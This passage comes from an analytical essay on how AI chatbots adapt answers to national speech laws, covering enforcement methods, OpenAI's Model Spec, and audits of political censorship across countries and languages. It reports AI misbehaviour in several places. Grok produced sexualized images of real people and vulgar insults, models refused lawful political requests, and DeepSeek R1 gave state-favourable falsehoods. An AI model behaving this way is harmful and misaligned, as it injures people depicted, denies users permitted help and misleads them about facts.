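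Critics consider the proposal unconstitutional. In a joint comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, EFF (2026) argued that the FTC would become the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. The groups also argued that the agency lacked authority to override state AI laws and that vague rules would let officials informally pressure developers. Their First Amendment objection is persuasive for political answers, since deciding whether an essay is ideologically distorted usually requires a view about the right answer. The objection is weaker when a company lies about which country's rules it follows.

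In August, MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission was considering suing YouTube over its removal of users' videos. In December 2025, the State Department imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and several civil society leaders who work against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of coercing American platforms to punish American viewpoints. Kaye (2026), in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, rejects this account and denies that European law involves censorship or viewpoint discrimination.

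Foreign governments have also come under pressure. *Two Targets, One Tactic as US Sanctions ICC and Silences #DisInfo2026* (Sulzer, 2026) describes a disinformation conference in Lithuania in October. According to a *Politico* report it cites, the State Department told its embassies to object orally, not in writing, to two panels, one on information manipulation from the United States and the other on American pressure on researchers. Canada, Lithuania and the EU's diplomatic service withdrew their support for the conference, but France did not.

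A staff report from the House Judiciary Committee (2025) argues that Europe's DSA forces companies to change their rules worldwide. The DSA's limit on removal orders is evidence against that claim, and the act does not expressly require a company to use its European policy in Texas. But Ferguson is right that a single policy is cheaper, so European law can still change what Americans see when companies choose to apply one policy everywhere.

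### Country by country, or the strictest rules everywhere

Under the three tiers, a model picks the answer that suits the user best within the legal and company limits. For user $i$ in jurisdiction $j$, who makes request $x$, that answer is

$$y^*=\arg\max_{y\in L_j\cap P}u_i(x,y)$$

Here $u_i(x,y)$ measures how well answer $y$ satisfies the user, $L_j$ again contains the lawful answers, and $P$ contains those the company allows (written $O_k$ in the first section). Under this approach, the provider applies each country's law only to users in that country.

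The alternative is to apply every country's limits to everyone. If $J$ is the set of countries where the provider operates, the model chooses from

$$P\cap\bigcap_{m\in J}L_m$$

An answer must now be lawful in all of those countries. Any answer that meets this requirement would also be allowed if the provider applied each country's rules separately, so the best available answer can never suit a user better and will sometimes suit them worse.

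In an example based on the second test request, with invented scores, an American who supports Taiwan's independence values a one-sided essay at 10, an even-handed one at 6 and a factual article about the island at 3. American law allows all three, so under the country-by-country approach the user gets the one-sided essay. If the provider also operates in mainland China and applies the strictest rules everywhere, the one-sided essay is unavailable and the even-handed one is risky. The American then gets the factual article, which is no benefit to Chinese users.

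With a single global rule, the provider doesn't need to know where anyone is, VPNs make no difference, and auditors have fewer versions to check. The rule also avoids some problems when users take answers across borders. But each government can then restrict speech for everybody, and the most restrictive one has the most influence. Ferguson's letter also suggests that applying foreign limits to Americans may itself be illegal, which would be a further drawback.

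The global rule also works badly for laws that require providers to do something, such as China's limit on refusals. A provider that refused every political question to satisfy all governments would fail the Chinese tests.

The most practical compromise is probably to enforce widely shared prohibitions, such as those on child sexual abuse material, everywhere, and to enforce disputed ones only in countries where they are law. The provider could still ban Holocaust denial worldwide as company policy. It might use one list of prohibitions for all 27 EU countries to save money, but French users would then lose answers that are illegal only in another member state.

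Neither formula specifies how to find $L_j$, and laws don't come as lists of forbidden answers. In practice, a provider works with an estimate:

$$\hat L_j=\{y:s_j(y)<\tau_j\}$$

A program scores how likely each answer $y$ is to break the law in jurisdiction $j$, giving a score $s_j(y)$. The provider allows answers that score below a threshold $\tau_j$. A lower threshold blocks more illegal answers but also more lawful ones.

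### Methods of enforcement

The easiest method is to put instructions in the system message. For example, the provider can tell the model that the user is in Germany and that it must not write Holocaust denial for publication. The provider can change this text within minutes and vary it for each user. But the model interprets the instruction along with everything else it reads, including the user's custom instructions and memories, so a strong user preference can outweigh a legal limit in practice, which the formula doesn't allow. The model may also comply at first and stop complying later in a long conversation, or apply the rule too broadly and refuse to help a teacher analyze denialist rhetoric.

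A provider could instead train a regional model version on examples of what is lawful in a country. The model would then learn the limit in training, so it wouldn't depend on written instructions that the user may argue with. Training takes longer than editing instructions, and each new version needs testing. A model trained to avoid arguments for Taiwan's independence may also become evasive about the island's elections. A European version would still have to deal with different national laws. Further training on one user's ratings could also weaken what the model has learned.

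An output filter checks the answer after the model writes it and can block it regardless of what the user wants. This comes closest to a true constraint, but only if the filter represents the law accurately. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech detection in reader comments on German newspaper sites, used the June 2024 version of OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter that other companies' software can use. It notes that the API did not consider country-specific legal nuances. Such a general harm filter could flag lawful abuse and miss a politely written denial essay.

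*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation APIs, finds that they both over-moderate and under-moderate hate speech aimed at groups. It also explains that these services return scores for different types of hate speech, and the customer decides which score is too high and whether to block the text or send it to a human reviewer. Two providers using the same service can therefore enforce different limits.

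Geoblocking disables a feature or certain outputs for users in a particular country. It works well for a separate function, such as an image tool that a country has banned. It works poorly for essays, because blocking all historical questions in Germany would stop far more lawful answers than illegal ones. It also depends on the location signals that were unreliable for the traveler in New York. In the Yahoo case, experts estimated that the company could identify about 70% of French users by internet address, and about 90% if it also asked people to declare their nationality. *Google v. CNIL* suggests that EU law can accept imperfect barriers, since Google only had to prevent or seriously discourage access.

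Finally, a provider can withdraw from a market. This removes most of the legal risk from future answers there, but users also lose all of the provider's lawful answers, including those about recipes and tax forms. Some will use a VPN or run an openly released model without the provider's restrictions. Withdrawal makes most sense when a law requires something the provider won't do anywhere, or when compliance costs more than the market is worth.

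### What a filter's error rates mean

Filters with impressive accuracy can still block many lawful answers, because illegal ones are usually rare. Consider an invented example in which a chatbot writes 10,000 answers and 100 are illegal. The filter catches 90% of the illegal answers and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones:

| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
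| Lawful answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The filter misses 10 illegal answers and blocks 198 lawful ones, so more than two thirds of the blocked answers are lawful. If only 10 of the 10,000 answers were illegal, the same filter would catch nine and block about 200 lawful ones.

Applying every country's filter worldwide makes this worse. Suppose five countries' filters each wrongly flag 2% of the answers that are lawful in all five, and their errors are independent. Together they would block $1-0.98^5$, or about 9.6%, of those answers. The figure would be lower if the filters tended to make the same mistakes.

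A user's profile could improve these results. The model probably gives illegal answers more often to people whose custom instructions demand Holocaust denial, so the provider could use a stricter threshold for them. But in Europe the provider would need a legal basis for using their beliefs this way. The stricter threshold would also block more lawful answers for people with unpopular opinions, including a former denier who now wants to understand the evidence.

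### A boundary classifier for personalized moderation

In *Personalization up to a Point*, Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a legal filter can limit a system that has adapted to each user. They studied content moderation, so their personalized models judged whether existing texts were hateful and did not write answers.

Their data came from an earlier collection of English social media texts that people had rated for toxicity from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). After filtering, it contained 93,153 texts rated by 15,563 people, with about five ratings per text. The researchers counted every score above 0 as hateful, which is a loose definition because a rude comment can be slightly toxic without expressing hatred of a group.

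The researchers trained two kinds of model. One learned the majority's judgment of each text. The other, which covered 2,883 people, had a shared component that read the text and a small separate component that learned each person's ratings. The researchers described 155 raters as "extreme" because they had often called texts harmless when most others considered them hateful. "Lenient" is a better description, since tolerating a hateful text doesn't make someone an extremist.

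The researchers measured legal violations with HateCheck, a set of 2,563 hateful and 1,165 non-hateful short test sentences. One hateful sentence threatens to shoot Muslims, and a matching non-hateful one threatens to shoot "you". Both threats may well be illegal, but only the first targets a protected group.

The table compares the models before any override. Macro F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a model's judgments match people's own ratings. It balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the hateful and non-hateful categories equal weight.

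| Model | Match with users' ratings (macro F1) | Hateful HateCheck sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.690 | 5.9% |
| Personalized, all users | 0.746 | 15.8% |
| Personalized, lenient users only | 0.673 | 58.2% |
| Boundary classifier alone | 0.579 | 0.4% |

Personalization helped lenient users most. Their score rose from 0.544 with the common model to 0.673 with the personalized one, while everyone else's rose from 0.693 to 0.746. But the personalized model also violated the boundary most often for lenient users, missing more than half of the hateful test sentences when it judged them on these users' behalf.

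The researchers then added the boundary classifier, an OpenAI model with a prompt describing illegal hate speech. (The paper's main text lists the model as GPT-4o-mini, while the appendix lists it as o4-mini.) The classifier labeled each text and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. If it labeled a text hateful with enough confidence and the personalized model did not, the classifier's label was used. It never overrode the personalized model's label when that label was hateful.

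This changed average user welfare, which the paper defines as agreement with a person's own ratings, by less than 1% at every confidence threshold tested. With a threshold of 95, the classifier overruled the model at least once for 6.0% of users, improving the match for 3.3% and worsening it for 2.7%. With a threshold of 85, it affected 33.0% of users. Slightly more of them gained than lost, with a median gain of 0.10 and a median loss of 0.07. Some users gained because the personalized model had let through texts they considered hateful.

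Lenient users did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. The paper describes them as "heavily penalized", which overstates the measured drop.

On HateCheck, the average user's F1 score rose by eight percentage points when the threshold fell from 100 to 95, and lenient users' scores rose by more than 30 points. Moscato and colleagues don't report how many hateful sentences were missed after the override, but their other results give an upper limit. Because the override can only add hateful labels, a provider that accepted all the classifier's judgments would miss at most the 0.4% of hateful sentences that the classifier misses by itself, compared with 58.2% for lenient users without the override.

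The classifier also wrongly flagged about 185 of the 1,165 non-hateful sentences, or 16%, judging by its F1 score of 0.936 and its low miss rate. HateCheck deliberately includes difficult cases, such as people quoting hateful language to condemn it, so the rate in ordinary conversation should be lower. Still, with a 16% false-alarm rate, the filter in the invented example would block 1,584 lawful answers instead of 198.

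The legal standard is the weakest part of the study. The paper says the DSA sets a standard for hate speech and makes Holocaust denial illegal, but the DSA leaves both to other laws. The definition the paper quotes comes from the 2008 framework decision and covers race, color, religion, descent, and national or ethnic origin. The classifier's prompt adds sex, gender, sexual orientation, age, and disability, drawing partly on national laws and a 2024 directive on violence against women. The combined list isn't the law of any particular member state, though it may be a sensible policy for a platform.

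HateCheck doesn't test the differences between national laws either. The researchers chose it for its clear-cut examples because they knew of no dataset labeled for violations of the DSA. Its sentences also lack details that many offenses depend on, such as whether the statement was public. When the researchers replaced the detailed prompt with one that told the model to recall the DSA's definition, the model caught the same share of hateful sentences, and its F1 score fell only from 0.936 to 0.927. Because the results changed so little, HateCheck is unlikely to show a difference between applying German law and applying French law.

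The general design is still useful, because a provider could replace the prompt with a better account of each country's law. It also keeps the legal check separate from what the system learns about its user. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that personalized moderation must meet platform-wide safety standards as well as each user's own limits. Its system becomes more permissive when a user repeatedly leaves severe content unflagged. If the legal limit were also an adjustable preference, that user could gradually teach the system to ignore it.

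Using a boundary classifier on a chatbot would be harder than using one on social media posts. The classifier would have to read a whole essay, which may express denial through selective evidence and academic language without any openly hateful sentence. A moderation system can hide a post, but a chatbot has to refuse, remove the illegal part or write something else, and the new answer needs checking too. The user can also rephrase the request until a version gets through. A provider would need to test all this on complete conversations with realistic user profiles, in each language and country where it offers the service.

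## What companies have promised and what they have done country by country

A provider that can enforce a country's speech law still has to decide how far that law should change its model's answers, and what to tell users about the changes. OpenAI has written unusually explicit rules on both points in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The Spec is company policy and partly a target. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind changes to the text.

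### OpenAI's levels of authority

The Model Spec ranks instructions so that a model can resolve conflicts between them. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels in the version of October 27, 2025:

| Level | Who sets the instruction | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing | No hateful content about protected groups |
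| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds to a conversation | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages | No erotica outside suitable contexts |
| Developer | The company that builds an application on the model | Root and system rules | A tutoring app that discusses only mathematics |
| User | The user, or a default in the Spec | For defaults, an explicit instruction from the user or developer | Objectivity |
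| Guideline | A default in the Spec | An explicit instruction, or context such as the user's history | No swearing |

According to OpenAI, the rules at the root level, its highest, mostly prohibit behavior that could contribute to catastrophes, cause direct physical harm, violate laws or undermine the ranking itself. Kirk and colleagues put legal limits and company limits in separate tiers, but OpenAI's root level contains both, so a user who runs into a root rule can't tell from its level whether a legislature or OpenAI chose it.

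Root rules are also the same for every copy of the model, while speech laws differ by country. A rule that applies only in Germany would fit better at the system level, which OpenAI created partly so that rules could vary with the product and with user characteristics such as age. This is an inference, since OpenAI's explanation of the system level doesn't mention countries.

### What the Spec allows a profile to change

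The two lowest levels of OpenAI's hierarchy, user-level defaults and guidelines, matter most for personalization. A model may depart from a guideline because of something it has noticed about the user, so it may take a looser tone with someone who often makes irreverent jokes. It needs an explicit instruction to depart from a user-level default. OpenAI puts truthfulness and objectivity at the user level because they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", so users who want a different factual stance have to ask for it.

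This resembles the distinction between style and values in the first section. Under the Spec, a model can infer and act on a user's style preferences, but it shouldn't infer a user's politics and slant the facts to match. Custom instructions can probably still change the slant, because the user wrote them.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for political persuasion. It forbids, at root level, content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he plans to vote for a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, but no persuasion tailored to him. OpenAI reasons that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

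The rule applies everywhere, including in the United States, where no law requires it, but it mainly restricts attempts to change someone's politics. A memory feature is more likely to repeat a user's existing politics back to them, and preventing that depends mostly on the objectivity default.

Applied to the three test requests, the October 2025 rules give roughly these results:

- **Taiwan.** The model can write the one-sided essay, because the user explicitly asked for one and OpenAI permits persuasive writing for a broad audience. It should not build the argument around fears or loyalties that it found in the user's memory.
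- **Holocaust denial.** The model should probably refuse in every country. The root rule on hateful content covers language that demeans a protected group, and a denial essay demeans Jews even if it contains no slurs.
- **Religious satire.** The model can probably mock the revered figure but not insult the believers. The inferred taste for irreverence may affect the tone.

A harder case is a user who pastes in a denial essay and asks for a German translation. Under another root rule, the model should translate, summarize or correct text that the user supplies, even if the result would normally be off limits. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the content, so transforming it adds little risk. That reasoning works for a moderator or a historian, but it is weaker in Germany if the user wants to publish the translation, since obtaining denial material in order to spread it can itself be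 an offense.

The translation rule lifts only the limits on restricted and sensitive content, so the Spec's separate rule against facilitating illicit behavior would still apply. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. The model would first have to know what the user planned to do with the text.

### Does the localization promise fit the legal exception?

The October 2025 Spec opens with "red-line principles", which are commitments by OpenAI itself. In one of them, which covers consumer products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that no principle above guideline level should give way to a user's customization or personalization, or to localization "except as it relates to legal compliance". This exception allows a national law to override even those principles.

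On February 6, 2026, OpenAI explained its plans for localized versions of ChatGPT in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It was testing a version for students in Estonia that incorporated the local curriculum, and exploring pilots with other countries. It also stated the same principle without the exception, saying that customization, personalization and localization "will not override the binding rules". A local version may sound different, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

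The February sentence, read literally, can't be true in a country whose law requires omissions. Leaving out a fact because a statute forbids it changes the substance of ChatGPT's answer, and leaving out one side of a dispute also changes the balance.

The two texts are consistent only if localization and legal compliance are separate. On this reading, OpenAI may adapt ChatGPT to Estonia's language and schools without altering the facts, and the October exception lets it omit content when a law requires that. The February post supports this reading, because in it OpenAI also promises to indicate "in each model response" any content omitted for legal reasons. The notice should state the type of information removed and the reason, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify added information, which would matter under a law that requires a chatbot to promote certain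 values.

The promise of a notice in every response is valuable, and much better than the vague, unexplained answers Indian users might get after a removal order. But a notice doesn't make the answer balanced. Suppose a country forbids criticism of its head of state, and a user there asks for the arguments for and against the leader's economic policy. If ChatGPT notes that the law required it to remove some criticism, the user knows to look elsewhere, but the answer still reads as an endorsement. Some governments may not permit even the notice. India's 2009 blocking rules, for example, require confidentiality about blocking requests.

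The promise also covers only content omitted "due to legal requirements". If OpenAI responded to a German law by making the same limit its own worldwide policy, an American user might get no notice. Ferguson at the FTC was worried about a similar situation.

Outside its consumer products, OpenAI encourages but doesn't require developers and administrators of organizational ChatGPT subscriptions to follow these additional principles. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which schools and universities buy for their students, so a school system might have more freedom to depart from the principles than the February post suggests. OpenAI says people can always use its consumer products for a transparent experience, but that doesn't help people in countries where ChatGPT isn't available.

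A government might also ask OpenAI to break its promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other first-party products. System messages are the quickest way to apply a country's rules. OpenAI could probably use one to tell the model not to write a certain kind of illegal propaganda without breaking the promise. Telling the model to describe a disputed territory only in the government's terms would be hard to reconcile with the promise, unless OpenAI extended the legal exception to this promise too.

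### The October 2026 version

OpenAI replaced the Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version derives its rules from five values. Models should do what people actually intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, leave people in control of their own choices, and care about them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also mentions a new default on following relevant social norms. Because norms differ between countries, this could become another route for localization, though users can override defaults.

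The legal exception is very likely still in place. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with an earlier version and finds the red-line principles unchanged and the hierarchy fundamentally the same. The summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't mention any change to localization or local law.

The explanation of root rules did change. According to Mowshowitz, who considers the change a bad one, it now puts more emphasis on exposing private information and "violating applicable laws", and less on physical harm. The word "applicable" is the difficult part for a chatbot used in many countries, because someone has to decide which country's law applies before the model can obey it. That can be uncertain, as the example of the traveler from Berlin showed.

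The most useful addition to OpenAI's Model Spec for personalization is a section called "Consider context carefully", which covers memories, past chats, files and tool results. Cornelißen (2026) describes its main rules in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German article for IT professionals. A model shouldn't use context merely because it is available. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't treat a one-time request from one setting as a lasting preference. Preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.

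When the user who mentioned being Catholic while asking for Good Friday recipes later asks about abortion, a model that followed the Spec would either answer without assuming the user's view or state its assumption and ask whether it is correct. That would also remove much of the data protection problem.

The Spec also requires "contextual integrity", which means respecting the setting in which someone shared information. In OpenAI's example, a woman has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. Political and religious beliefs deserve the same care. A user who confided support for Taiwan's independence might face serious trouble if that view appeared in an email to a business partner in Shanghai.

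Cornelißen reports that the model should answer fully and correctly when asked how it used context. ChatGPT may currently fall short of this because the sources it lists under an answer can be incomplete.

### Rules at other companies

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets companies that build products on Claude change its defaults within Anthropic's limits, and lets users make further changes within the limits those companies set. By default, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why. A user in a restrictive country would then learn that a limit exists but not necessarily that a law is behind it, whereas OpenAI has promised to give the reason.

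Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles, which he describes as rules of action, with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are probably easier to adapt to national law, since a company can add one for Germany and remove it when the law changes. It is harder to see how a model could have a different character in each country.

Google, Meta and xAI forbid unlawful use of their AI in their usage policies. These clauses make the user responsible for obeying the law. They don't cover how a model's own answers change between countries, which someone with a personalized assistant would need to know.

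In March 2024, shortly after the dispute over Gemini's answer about Modi, Google announced restrictions on the election questions that Gemini would answer in India. It introduced similar restrictions for other elections that year and sent users to Google Search instead. Gemini would not help users compare candidates in light of their own values, whatever those values were. Google described this as caution, not as compliance with a particular law.

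Microsoft leaves more of the decision to its business customers. Companies that run models on its Azure cloud service can adjust how strictly its filters treat hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. These general categories don't correspond to any country's criminal code, so a customer in Munich still has to work out what German law requires.

xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. It started after an unauthorized change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Published prompts let outsiders look for instructions about a particular country. They would not reveal a separate filter that blocks answers after the model has written them.

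### Grok's image limits and the national blocks

Companies' decisions under pressure are more informative than their policies. In the best-documented case, Grok produced images of undressed women and children for users of X around the start of 2026. The Indian inquiry was one of several. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within the week.

On January 14, X announced two measures. The first applied to all users worldwide and stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The second blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The announcement didn't list the jurisdictions, so users couldn't check which law the company thought applied to them.

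The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later in January, after receiving assurances about safeguards. Indonesia followed on February 1 but reserved the right to block Grok again. The promised safeguards didn't work reliably. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in mid and late January still obtained sexualized images, including when they told it that the people shown did not consent.

Regulators in Britain, the EU, India and California were pressing the company in the same weeks, and X was also losing public support over the images, so the worldwide editing limit cannot be credited to the three governments alone. The company applied a global rule to altering photographs of real people, where there is a clear victim and wide agreement that the practice is wrong, and a country-specific rule to generated images whose legality varies more. This is essentially the compromise described in the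 previous section, though X adopted it only after the harm had occurred.

National blocks are a blunt measure. While the blocks on Grok lasted, people in the three countries also couldn't use it for help with homework or translation. None of the blocks involved users' personal settings.

### Turkey's order against Grok's posts

In July 2025, after an update, Grok answered Turkish users on X with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. The Ankara prosecutor opened an investigation, and on July 9 a court ordered access blocks.

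Turkey's order covered about 50 posts and left Grok itself available, though news reports called it the country's first ban on an AI tool. It treated the chatbot's replies like any other posts on X. Like an Indian removal order, it did not stop Grok from producing the same insult for the next person who asked.

xAI was dealing with a larger scandal at the same time, because Grok had also praised Hitler in English. The company deleted posts and said it would block hate speech before Grok published it. Any improvement that Turkish officials noticed may therefore have come from a global correction. A worldwide ban on insulting Erdoğan would be much harder to defend than a worldwide ban on praising Hitler, since harsh mockery of a president is lawful in the United States and in much of Europe.

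### China: absence and local partners

The main American chatbots are not officially available in mainland China. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers in China who had been using its models through other software. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. It cited legal, regulatory and security reasons, including the risk that these companies would have to share data with Chinese authorities.

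Speech law is only part of the explanation for this. The Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT, and an American provider would have to consider national security policy and competition from Chinese companies. But the speech rules would be a serious obstacle by themselves. A provider would have to pass tests on core socialist values, which would be very difficult while keeping OpenAI's promise not to change the balance of facts.

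Apple has too many customers in China to avoid the market. Its Apple Intelligence features can pass questions to ChatGPT in other countries, but in China the company needed a partner whose models the authorities had approved. It talked to several Chinese companies, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple had chosen Alibaba. Bloomberg reported that month that Alibaba would supply software to filter the output of Apple's own on-device models. The features were still unavailable on iPhones sold in mainland China at the end of 2025.

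In the reported design, Alibaba's software would in effect be a boundary classifier that enforces the state's limits, while Apple's model could adapt to the user. This would let Apple keep much of its own technology, but a customer who received an altered answer might not know whether Apple, Alibaba or a Chinese regulator was responsible.

A company's withdrawal from a country can also be brief. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there. It restored access about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Satisfying a government that objects to ChatGPT's answers would require a much larger concession, but OpenAI could satisfy the Italian authority without changing what ChatGPT said about politics or religion.

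### Counting government requests

OpenAI's regular transparency reports include figures on government requests for user data, which can include what someone typed. These figures matter to anyone who has confided a forbidden opinion to a chatbot, but they don't cover government demands to change the model's answers.

Google, Meta and Microsoft have long published reports counting government requests to remove or restrict content such as search results and posts. These reports are poorly suited to instructions that a chatbot avoid a subject, because such an instruction doesn't target a specific web address and could affect thousands of future answers. A useful report would count these instructions separately and give the country, the legal basis, the subject, and whether the company changed its model for one country or all countries. OpenAI's notices would identify what is missing from an individual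 answer, while aggregate figures could show whether one government was responsible for most omissions.

Without such figures, any ranking of the three resolutions is a judgment based on well-publicized cases. For text, a single global rule is probably the most common. OpenAI's root rules on hateful and extremist content apply in every conversation, so they settle many requests before national law becomes relevant. Country-specific limits appear more often when a government objects to something specific, such as an image feature or a list of posts. Full withdrawal is rarer, and in China it has several causes besides speech law.

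The global rule also has the least visible effect on individual users. When X blocks a type of image in one country, people there can learn from friends abroad that it is still available elsewhere, but users have no such comparison when a company stops its model from writing something for everyone. They may then mistake the company's choice for a legal requirement.

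## What tests show about answers across countries, languages and users

A user who gets a refusal can't easily find out how the same chatbot would have answered someone in another country or with other opinions. Researchers can test this by sending one request many times and changing a single detail. Some studies count only explicit refusals, while others also count evasive answers, false answers or answers that repeat a government's position, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

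### Political questions and models made in China

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models released between 2023 and 2025. They usually asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

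DeepSeek also gave a completely inaccurate answer about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the American models, so inaccuracy was less consistent across the Chinese models than refusal was.

The differences were much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain them. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model tested in a version from before the Interim Measures took effect. That suggests regulation matters, but the evidence comes from only one model, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown a cause.

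Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a more controlled design. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government, making 216 prompts. The table shows how often models explicitly refused in English.

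| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain these gaps, because the requested activity was the same each time. The American models refused almost only when the request concerned China, even though their developers don't officially offer them in mainland China. A refusal tied to one country is therefore weak evidence that a provider is obeying that country's law.

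The Chinese models often refused requests that supported the government. Averaged over the three settings, they refused 54% of requests to organize people in support of the government, but only 42% of requests to express criticism without organizing anyone.

### Chinese models running abroad

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can run a copy. DeepSeek's app adds filters on its servers that can interrupt or overwrite an answer, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Running the weights elsewhere avoids those filters but doesn't change what the model learned.

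Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek's R1 model still censors answers when people run it privately. They generated 30 English questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the topics. In a larger collection of prompts that R1 had censored, 97% of the answers recited a position favorable to China and only 3% were refusals, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China.

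*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) supports this finding. It was published by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, mostly on servers in the United States, and switched off those services' own filters. R1 still refused 30% of requests about the restrictive countries and 4% of the others. DeepSeek-V3 refused 35% and 7%.

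Further training can remove these restrictions. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by training them on its outputs, and they censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar result from the company CTGT, which distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared only those two models, using 152 pairs of prompts.

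But distillation can pass censorship to the new model. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 other training examples, the resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. A company that builds on a Chinese model has to test its own version, because it can't predict the result from the original model's behavior or another company's success.

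### Language and location

All of the models in Pan and Xu's study refused more often in Chinese than in English, though the gap between languages was smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the way Chinese models refused also varied with language. They deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by pointing users to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

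American models' answers also change with language. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that compared pairs of answers each model gave to the same political questions in both languages. The Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time for Claude Opus, 84% for GPT-4o, 73% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Claude Sonnet. If language made no difference, the figure would be around 50%.

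The same study gives good evidence that training data can cause such a shift. The researchers took Meta's Llama 2, whose training data had included little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news texts. The retrained model gave a more favorable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Claude or GPT because the developers of those models don't open the training process to outsiders.

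A US government evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, found a similar pattern in a Chinese open-weight model. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. English-only tests can therefore greatly understate how often a model's answers to Chinese speakers agree with the party.

Language can also matter where the law is the same. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models with questions about Swiss referendums. Gemini refused 98% of brief questions in German but 54% in Romansh, and only 13% when the prompt gave full context. Grok refused far more often in French than in German when the prompts were longer. The same federal law applies to Swiss voters whichever of these languages they use, so legal compliance is a poor explanation for the differences.

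None of these studies tests whether an answer depends on where the user is. The Oversight Board sent all its requests in English from Australia and varied only the country they were about. Someone in Sydney who asks for a flyer about Thailand's king is in a different legal position from someone in Bangkok making the same request, and a provider that used geoblocking might well answer them differently.

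### What a model does with a user's politics

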